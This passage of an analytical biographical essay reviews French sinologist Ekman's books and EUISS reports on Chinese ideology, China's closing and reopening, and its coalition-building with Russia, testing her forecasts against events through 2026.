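The speeches Xi gives to cadres are better evidence than the ones he gives to foreigners. In January 2013 he told members of the Central Committee that they had to build a socialism "superior to capitalism", which he would not say if he were trying to reassure investors. But a leader also has reasons to talk this way to subordinates, since shared language helps test loyalty and keep discipline. The Party also decides what outsiders can read, and its journal *Qiushi* did not publish the 2013 speech until 2019.

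The texts are a more reliable guide to how officials will behave, because cadres have to study them, repeat them and show that they are carrying them out, whatever Xi or the cadres privately think. This may be enough for someone who wants to know what Chinese institutions will do next year.

Decisions in which leaders followed ideology despite harm to their other interests would help show what they believe. Ekman offered Hong Kong as an example, arguing in 2020 that Beijing would accept damage to the city as a financial centre to control it politically. She was right that the economic damage would not stop Beijing. But a leadership with no interest in Marx might also accept heavy damage to end mass protests on its territory.

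Interviews could fill some of the gap, but they have become harder to get. In a conversation with IRIS (2024), a correspondent described Chinese contacts who blocked him on WeChat within hours of talking to him. He had begun to censor himself while gathering information, to avoid endangering anyone who might answer. If other researchers face the same problem, they will depend even more on official texts.

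On 16 June 2020 Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, awarded Ekman the Prix du livre de géopolitique for *Rouge vif* (Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, *7e édition du Prix du livre de géopolitique*, 2020). The other finalists were Hugo Micheron's book on French jihadism and Jean-Michel Valantin's on the United States, China and the planetary crisis. Le Drian had helped to found the prize in 2013 and chaired its jury of researchers, senior officials and journalists. Ekman was on the jury by 2023.

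Lire la Société, the association that helps run the prize, says the main criteria are the interest of the subject, factual accuracy and accessibility to non-specialists. The award is a good sign that the book was clear and timely, but weaker evidence on the dispute among specialists about how far China is communist.

### *Dernier vol pour Pékin*

The second book, *Dernier vol pour Pékin* ("Last Flight to Beijing"), appeared in November 2022, when China had been almost closed to foreign visitors for more than two and a half years. Ekman (2022) argued that the era of a relatively open China was over and that the country was closing itself to the West, above all to the United States, while trying to build an alternative coalition around Russia. To her, China also seemed ready to accept the consequences of its ideological and strategic choices. She expected trade to do little to soften the conflict.

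She calls the result *bimondialisation*, a globalisation split between two hostile groups of countries. Goods, money and technology still cross borders, but increasingly within each group. The idea resembles the two-pole scenario in her Belt and Road study, and at the 2019 hearing she had already called a "bipolarisation of globalisation" possible. By 2022 she was treating the separation as under way.

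Ekman used hundreds of official statements as evidence, along with figures, testimonies and examples she collected over three years. China was very difficult to enter for most of that time, so she probably had fewer chances to do the kind of fieldwork behind *Rouge vif*.

*Le Monde* reviewed the book, according to the EUISS. In *Politique étrangère*, Dominique David called Ekman a remarkable specialist and found valuable answers in the book about what kind of power China is. Ifri, her former employer, publishes that journal.

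### After the borders reopened

The title's claim went out of date almost at once. On 7 December 2022, after protests in several cities, the Chinese government abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy of lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. A month later it stopped quarantining people arriving from abroad. Flammarion nevertheless kept the title and the description of a finished era for the paperback of *Dernier vol pour Pékin* (Ekman, 2024).

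The reversal of zero-Covid also weakens the argument that Beijing would accept the damage from its choices. Xi had presented the policy as proof that China's system was superior, but he still gave it up when the economic damage and public anger became too great. Beijing's actions in Hong Kong support the argument. The difference may be that the Party was protecting its own power there, while by late 2022 the lockdowns had started to threaten it.

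China's visa policy then moved in the opposite direction from the one Ekman had described. From December 2023, citizens of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain could visit China for 15 days without a visa. Beijing later extended the stay to 30 days, added most of the EU and prolonged the policy to the end of 2026. The policy did not initially include Americans, who could use only a visa-free transit scheme. In 2025 there were still far fewer direct flights between China and the United States than in 2019.

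Ekman's thesis of a China closing to "the West" cannot easily explain visa-free travel for Europeans. What she told the deputies in 2019 explains it better. She said China might be returning to the old communist tactic of the united front, in which one courts the undecided in order to isolate the main enemy, and she thought France and the rest of Europe were among those it would court. Tourists can now enter easily, but China has not become open in every way. The correspondent who spoke to IRIS described a country where officials and scholars had become afraid to talk.

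Trade did not contract either. In *La Chine dans tous ses états*, Sautede (2026) puts China's total foreign trade in 2025 at $6.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion, with a record goods surplus of $1.2 trillion, and counts more than 60 countries for which China is the largest trading partner. Exports on this scale show that China has not closed itself off economically, although foreign direct investment in the country fell to $107 billion.

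In 2019, Dubois de Prisque had described a more one-sided policy, in which China wants others to depend on it while it depends less on them. Ekman made a similar point in 2020, when she said that Beijing was developing trade with Southeast Asia to rely less on the American market. The 2025 figures fit this description better than they fit a general closing, since Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth that year while exports to Southeast Asia and the EU grew.

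Her argument about technology did not depend on closed borders, and it has held up better. In October 2022, a month before the book came out, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China introduced export controls on gallium and germanium in 2023 and on several rare earths in 2025. In November 2025, the two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year, but the United States kept its main controls on chips and China continued to work towards self-sufficiency.

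Even here, China calls for technological openness and has founded an international organisation on AI, according to IDDRI, a French research institute. Some analysts suspect that China is doing this to establish its companies in foreign markets by undercutting competitors. If they are right, its promotion of openness is part of the competition between the two groups.

The partnership with Russia did not depend on the pandemic either. Chinese customs recorded almost 30% more trade with Russia in 2022 than in 2021, and Xi visited Moscow in March 2023. The idea of two hostile groups is harder to defend, because most of the EU is politically aligned with the United States but still trades heavily with China. The United States and China, the two main rivals, also stayed in contact at the highest level. When Donald Trump was about to visit Beijing in 2026, Ekman told French broadcasters, according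 to the EUISS, that China still wanted to surpass the United States by 2049 and thought it needed a coalition to do so, "particularly with Russia".

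## China's coalition-building and the post of Research Director, 2022 to 2026

Ekman had described this coalition at length in *China and the battle of coalitions*, published in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. She pointed out that analysts were watching Joe Biden rebuild America's alliances and paying much less attention to Beijing's efforts to win governments over. She thought the United States and the EU underestimated those efforts and too often assumed they would fail.

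### The circle of friends

Xi Jinping proposed a "global network of partners" at a conference on foreign affairs in November 2014. He calls the countries in it the "circle of friends". Soviet diplomats had earlier spoken of "friends", and Mao adopted the term. By 2017 Yang Jiechi, then one of China's top diplomats, was claiming that the circle covered the whole world.

As in Ekman's 2019 paper, these friends are partners, not treaty allies. China promises them no military help and expects none. It wants them to support its positions on Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea, or at least not criticise them. A country can become a security partner by joining military exercises or endorsing Chinese security concepts. Ekman also expected some buyers of Chinese technology to become security partners as they moved on to military or dual-use products. In return, China may offer loans,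 technology and easier access to senior officials. During the pandemic it also offered vaccines.

China ranks some friends above others, and its officials call Pakistan, Cambodia and Serbia "iron-clad friends". In 2017 Beijing gave priority to its neighbours and to major powers, but Ekman found that from 2020 Chinese diplomats' Twitter posts increasingly divided the world into "Western countries" and the rest. The diplomats still courted American allies. China and Australia both signed the Asia-Pacific trade agreement RCEP in November 2020, the same year Beijing imposed heavy trade sanctions on Australia.

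### Votes at the United Nations

China was slow to learn how to build voting coalitions. In 2011 it tried and failed to amend a resolution on minorities that Austria supported. Marc Limon, who runs the Universal Rights Group in Geneva, told Ekman that China "was just really bad at it". Around 2012 or 2013, Chinese delegates began to speak at meetings of every size and to lobby much harder.

By 2020 Beijing had won the leadership of four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, those for food, telecommunications, industrial development and civil aviation. But two of the four Chinese heads had left office before Ekman's report came out, and an American succeeded a third in January 2023.

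Ekman's main evidence is the number of governments that signed statements supporting China at the UN Human Rights Council. In July 2020 Belarus read out a statement on Xinjiang with 46 signatories, including China. In June 2021 Canada and more than 40 other countries urged Beijing to give the UN's human rights chief immediate access to the region. China answered with a statement from 69 countries, though Chinese media at first counted 65. They reached a total above 90 by adding more than 20 governments that planned to speak separately, but Ekman found this total hard to confirm. Belarus also spoke for 70 countries on Hong Kong in March 2021.

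Beijing often prefers to let another country take the lead. In June 2021 Belarus called for a vote on a resolution against arms deliveries to Myanmar. Only Belarus voted against it, while 119 countries voted in favour and 36, including China and Russia, abstained. China also helps set up "groups of friends" at the UN. One of these, which says it defends the UN Charter, had 17 member states, including Russia, Iran and Syria. Another, on the safety of peacekeepers, brought together 49 countries and regional organisations. Ekman thought it was too early to tell whether the groups affected voting.

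These methods sometimes backfire. Some developing countries no longer see China as one of them, and others resent the pressure its diplomats put on them. In June 2019 China and Russia blocked a Security Council move to condemn the killing of civilians in Sudan, which unpleasantly surprised many African governments. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told Ekman that some governments had appeared on published lists of China's supporters without having formally agreed. The totals may therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

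The size of the coalition also depends on what counts as support. Ekman estimated that China and Russia had only about 20 "hardcore" supporters, and that about half of the UN's members were trying to avoid both camps. Most of the 69 signatories that supported China on Xinjiang must therefore have been outside the hard core, and signing did not commit them to supporting China on anything else.

Later events confirmed that Beijing could win enough support from other governments. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on Xinjiang. Two years later Pakistan spoke for 80 countries in China's defence at the General Assembly. The vote is the better evidence because it blocked the debate, though it was close enough that the 11 abstaining governments could have changed the result.

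### Russia's part

Ekman puts Russia at the centre of the network. Xi and Vladimir Putin had met in person 38 times in the decade after Xi took over the Party. On 4 February 2022 they issued a joint statement that described a friendship with "no limits". Russia supported China's position on Taiwan, China supported Russia's demand for security guarantees in Europe, and both opposed NATO enlargement. China's hostility to NATO had grown after May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese nationals. Beijing has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

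Ekman concluded from the statement's length and structure that the two governments had planned their rapprochement in detail and that the relationship was "extremely cohesive". A joint text is good evidence of shared grievances, but it doesn't show how much either government would sacrifice for the other. According to EUISS, *Le Monde* quoted the report in an article on why Xi kept to Putin's position on Ukraine.

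The first UN votes on the war showed that some of China's friends did not side with Russia. On 2 March 2022, 40 countries abstained or voted against a resolution demanding that Russia end its military operations. China abstained, but Cambodia and Serbia, two of its "iron-clad friends", voted for the resolution.

Ekman thought only an acute dispute between Beijing and Moscow was likely to hold the coalition back much, and she saw no sign of one. She conceded that a change of leader in either country could weaken the coalition's ideological basis.

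### The scenario for 2027 and the advice to the EU

The last chapter is an imagined history of the years to 2027. In it, the two coalitions have separate payment systems, telecommunications networks and flight connections. UN votes have become tests of loyalty, and fewer countries manage to avoid taking sides.

Several things Ekman expected happened early. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and Italy left the Belt and Road Initiative in 2023, the year she had given. She also expected China's forum with central and eastern European countries to shrink from 17 members to 13. Lithuania had already left, and Estonia and Latvia left in August 2022, reducing the forum to 14.

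The economic forecast has been less accurate. Ekman imagined that by 2027 the two sides would depend on each other so little that neither would fear the other's sanctions. But in 2024 Chinese banks were delaying or refusing payments from Russia because they feared American sanctions. After Donald Trump and Xi met in 2025 for the first time in six years, EUISS reported that Ekman had told Radio France that "strong interdependencies still exist" and that both governments could exploit them. She called it a period of transition, so she may still expect the forecast to come true later.

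Her biggest mistake was about the West. In the scenario, the EU, NATO and the United States under Biden cooperate ever more closely, and there is no second Trump presidency.

Ekman advised the EU to look for support beyond its usual "like-minded" partners and to accept that some governments do not want to choose between China and the United States. The EU could invite countries that avoid the term "Indo-Pacific" to join projects under an "Indo-Pacific +" label. She also wanted quick results from Global Gateway, the EU's plan to mobilise up to €300 billion for infrastructure abroad, and more diplomats and money to win over many countries at short notice. European diplomats could prepare better by studying China's habits, because Beijing tends to repeat proposals, such as one for a development bank that it has made in one forum after another.

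This advice is sensible, but it does not fit easily with her view that the contest is mainly between democracies and authoritarian governments. If a country's political system largely determined which side it took, the EU would have little to gain from courting undecided countries.

The report also contains another explanation, resentment of rich countries. By July 2021 the world had distributed almost 3.3 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine, but only 1% had gone to the poorest countries. The African Union's vaccine envoy complained that European factories had not sent Africa a single dose. The EU later promised the continent 450 million. In March 2023 Ekman wrote about the division between rich and poor countries in a chapter for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. EUISS lists it as *The War in Ukraine and the Growing North-South Divide*. A North-South division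 puts democracies such as India and Brazil on the same side as many authoritarian governments, so it differs considerably from the division in the 2022 report.

### Évian and the place of AI

In early June 2026 EUISS warned in a commentary on the coming G7 summit at Évian in France that the Western alliance was weakening while "an anti-Western coalition led by China is rapidly consolidating". This should count as the institute's view, but Ekman argued much the same in public. EUISS quotes her telling AFP that China was building "a rival coalition of countries" and had quite clearly sided with Russia and Iran. She thought it was gradually giving up its strategic ambiguity. That is a change from 2022, when she treated ambiguity as one of the strengths of China's approach.

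The institute's best evidence is military. Iran supplied Russia with drones, North Korea sent ammunition and soldiers, and China exported components with civilian and military uses. China and Russia also coordinated their votes at the UN, including on the Strait of Hormuz. This shows that a few governments hostile to the United States help one another in wartime, but it is much weaker evidence that many developing countries have joined them. The institute concedes that many of China's diplomatic initiatives may look as if they are done for show, but argues that Beijing designs them mainly to bring countries together.

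According to the commentary, AI is one of the technologies that hold the coalition together. Along with Huawei's 5G equipment, Chinese AI platforms and services help Beijing spread its norms and standards in developing countries and displace American and European ones. The institute also notes that the declaration Xi and Putin issued in May 2026 covered AI governance and technical standards. It wanted the G7 to respond with an "ambitious normative agenda" for AI and other technology.

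AI was less prominent in the 2022 report. Ekman listed it among the technologies that China could export to strengthen bilateral ties, especially with authoritarian governments that wanted surveillance tools. She quoted the February 2022 statement's promise of more dialogue on AI governance, and in her scenario China and Russia go on to promote joint AI norms through the UN.

AI products plausibly carry standards with them, but the commentary gives no example of a country that changed its rules after adopting a Chinese platform. The lock-in that Ekman had described for smart cities is probably weaker for AI services, since an office can often switch from one to another.

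On 17 June, heads of leading AI companies joined a working lunch at Évian on "safe, rapid, and efficient AI adoption". The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, thought the companies took part almost as equals of national leaders. The lunch's title suggests that the leaders were at least as interested in using AI as in agreeing on rules for it.

The summit as a whole went better than the institute had feared. Ifri called the display of unity highly significant and counted nine joint statements, with substantial commitments on economic security. But Fix (2026), a historian writing for the US Council on Foreign Relations, considered the agreement on Iran and Ukraine deeply fragile.

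Ekman was no more reassured by November, when Xi, Putin and Trump met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, a meeting she assessed in the EUISS commentary *When China and Russia jointly exploit Trump’s weaknesses* (2026). Russia had proposed the meeting, China hosted it, and Xi and Putin worked closely together to prepare it. The United States again appeared reluctant to consult its allies, although countries that support Ukraine were gathering in Berlin at the same time. Trump phoned them after the meeting. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, described Trump's faith in Putin's goodwill as "unshakable".

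Ekman argues that China and Russia still want to weaken the United States and see Trump's presidency as a chance to do so faster. She admits that it is unclear how far Trump believes what Beijing and Moscow say. The meeting supports her view that the two governments coordinate better than Washington and its allies. But it is also further evidence against the idea of two closed camps, since Trump was negotiating with the other side without America's partners.

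### States that work with both sides

Many governments cooperate with both China and the West. France invited India and Brazil to Évian, although both belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that China and Russia helped to enlarge in 2023. The European Policy Centre's *The future of EU economic security lies beyond the G7* names the same two countries as possible partners against Chinese industrial overcapacity. During the war in Iran, China received officials from Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Vietnam. Spain is in NATO, and Vietnam has a dispute with China in the South China Sea. According to EUISS, Ekman told France Info that this was a form of opportunism and that China wanted to look stable and responsible next to the United States. Her explanation seems right, but it describes a China that is courting governments on all sides.

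In the Évian commentary, EUISS acknowledges that the divide is "far from absolute" and that many countries try to remain non-aligned. It adds that a growing number take part in Chinese-led initiatives that belong to the coalition, "whether consciously or not". This is a very loose use of the word "coalition", because a government that does not know it has joined one is unlikely to sacrifice anything for the other members.

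*China’s coalition-building in the Indo-Pacific* (Loke and Guo, 2025) distinguishes "connectivity", which creates links and networks, from "association", which creates a sense of belonging. It finds that Beijing is becoming more skilled at both, which supports Ekman's view that its efforts deserve attention. But a country can accept a Chinese railway or telecommunications network without feeling that it belongs to China's side, and Ekman and the EUISS sometimes treat connectivity as evidence of association.

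Cooperation between China and Russia is also uneven in practice. In May 2026 Xi and Putin signed 40 agreements and a 47-page declaration, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Trump Has Strengthened the China-Russia Alliance More Than Ever* (2026). Yet they could not reach a final agreement on Power of Siberia 2, a gas pipeline that Russia badly wants now that it has lost most of its European market. The EUISS cites this as an example of the limits to the rapprochement. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Friends ‘un-united’* (2025) adds that Russia's strategic ties with India worry China, though it doubts that Putin would join an American effort against Beijing. CEPA's *Beijing and Moscow’s Durable Authoritarian Alignment*, part of a two-year study of the partnership's strengths and weaknesses, calls the alignment durable, which seems fair. So far Ekman has been right that the two governments would stay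 together, but "extremely cohesive" was too strong.

China's economy may be a more serious limit. Ekman wrote in 2022 that China's ability to attract partners depended closely on its economic power, and that the country might have the world's largest economy before 2030. EUISS director Steven Everts described a weaker China in *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026), written after an institute visit that year. He reports that official growth was 4.5%, but that analysts in China privately put it below 3%. People in the financial sector told the visitors that borrowers were not repaying roughly one loan in five. These private estimates are hard to check. If they are close to the truth, Beijing will have less money to lend to its partners, although weak demand at home also gives Chinese companies a reason to sell those partners cheap technology.

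### Research Director

By July 2026 Ekman had moved from the Asia portfolio to the post of Research Director. That month's EUISS team page lists Tim Rühlig, who edited the 2018 report on political values with her, under "Asia - Global China".

The exact date of Ekman's appointment as Research Director is uncertain. EUISS's *Organisation chart* (2025) shows that the post already existed in October 2025, separate from the Asia post. *Organisation chart* (2026) shows the same arrangement in March 2026, but neither chart names the holder. Senior analysts normally stay at the institute for three to five years. Ekman arrived in September 2019, so a five-year stay would have ended in September 2024. She may have changed posts around then, but this is a guess. Some biographies are out of date. In July 2026, the website of Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, still listed her as a senior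 analyst.

The charts list the Research Director below Everts and first among the analysts, but do not describe the duties. Her title suggests that she oversees all of the institute's research, including subjects far from China, such as defence policy and the Western Balkans. She has kept writing about China, including the Shenzhen commentary published under her name on 25 November 2026.
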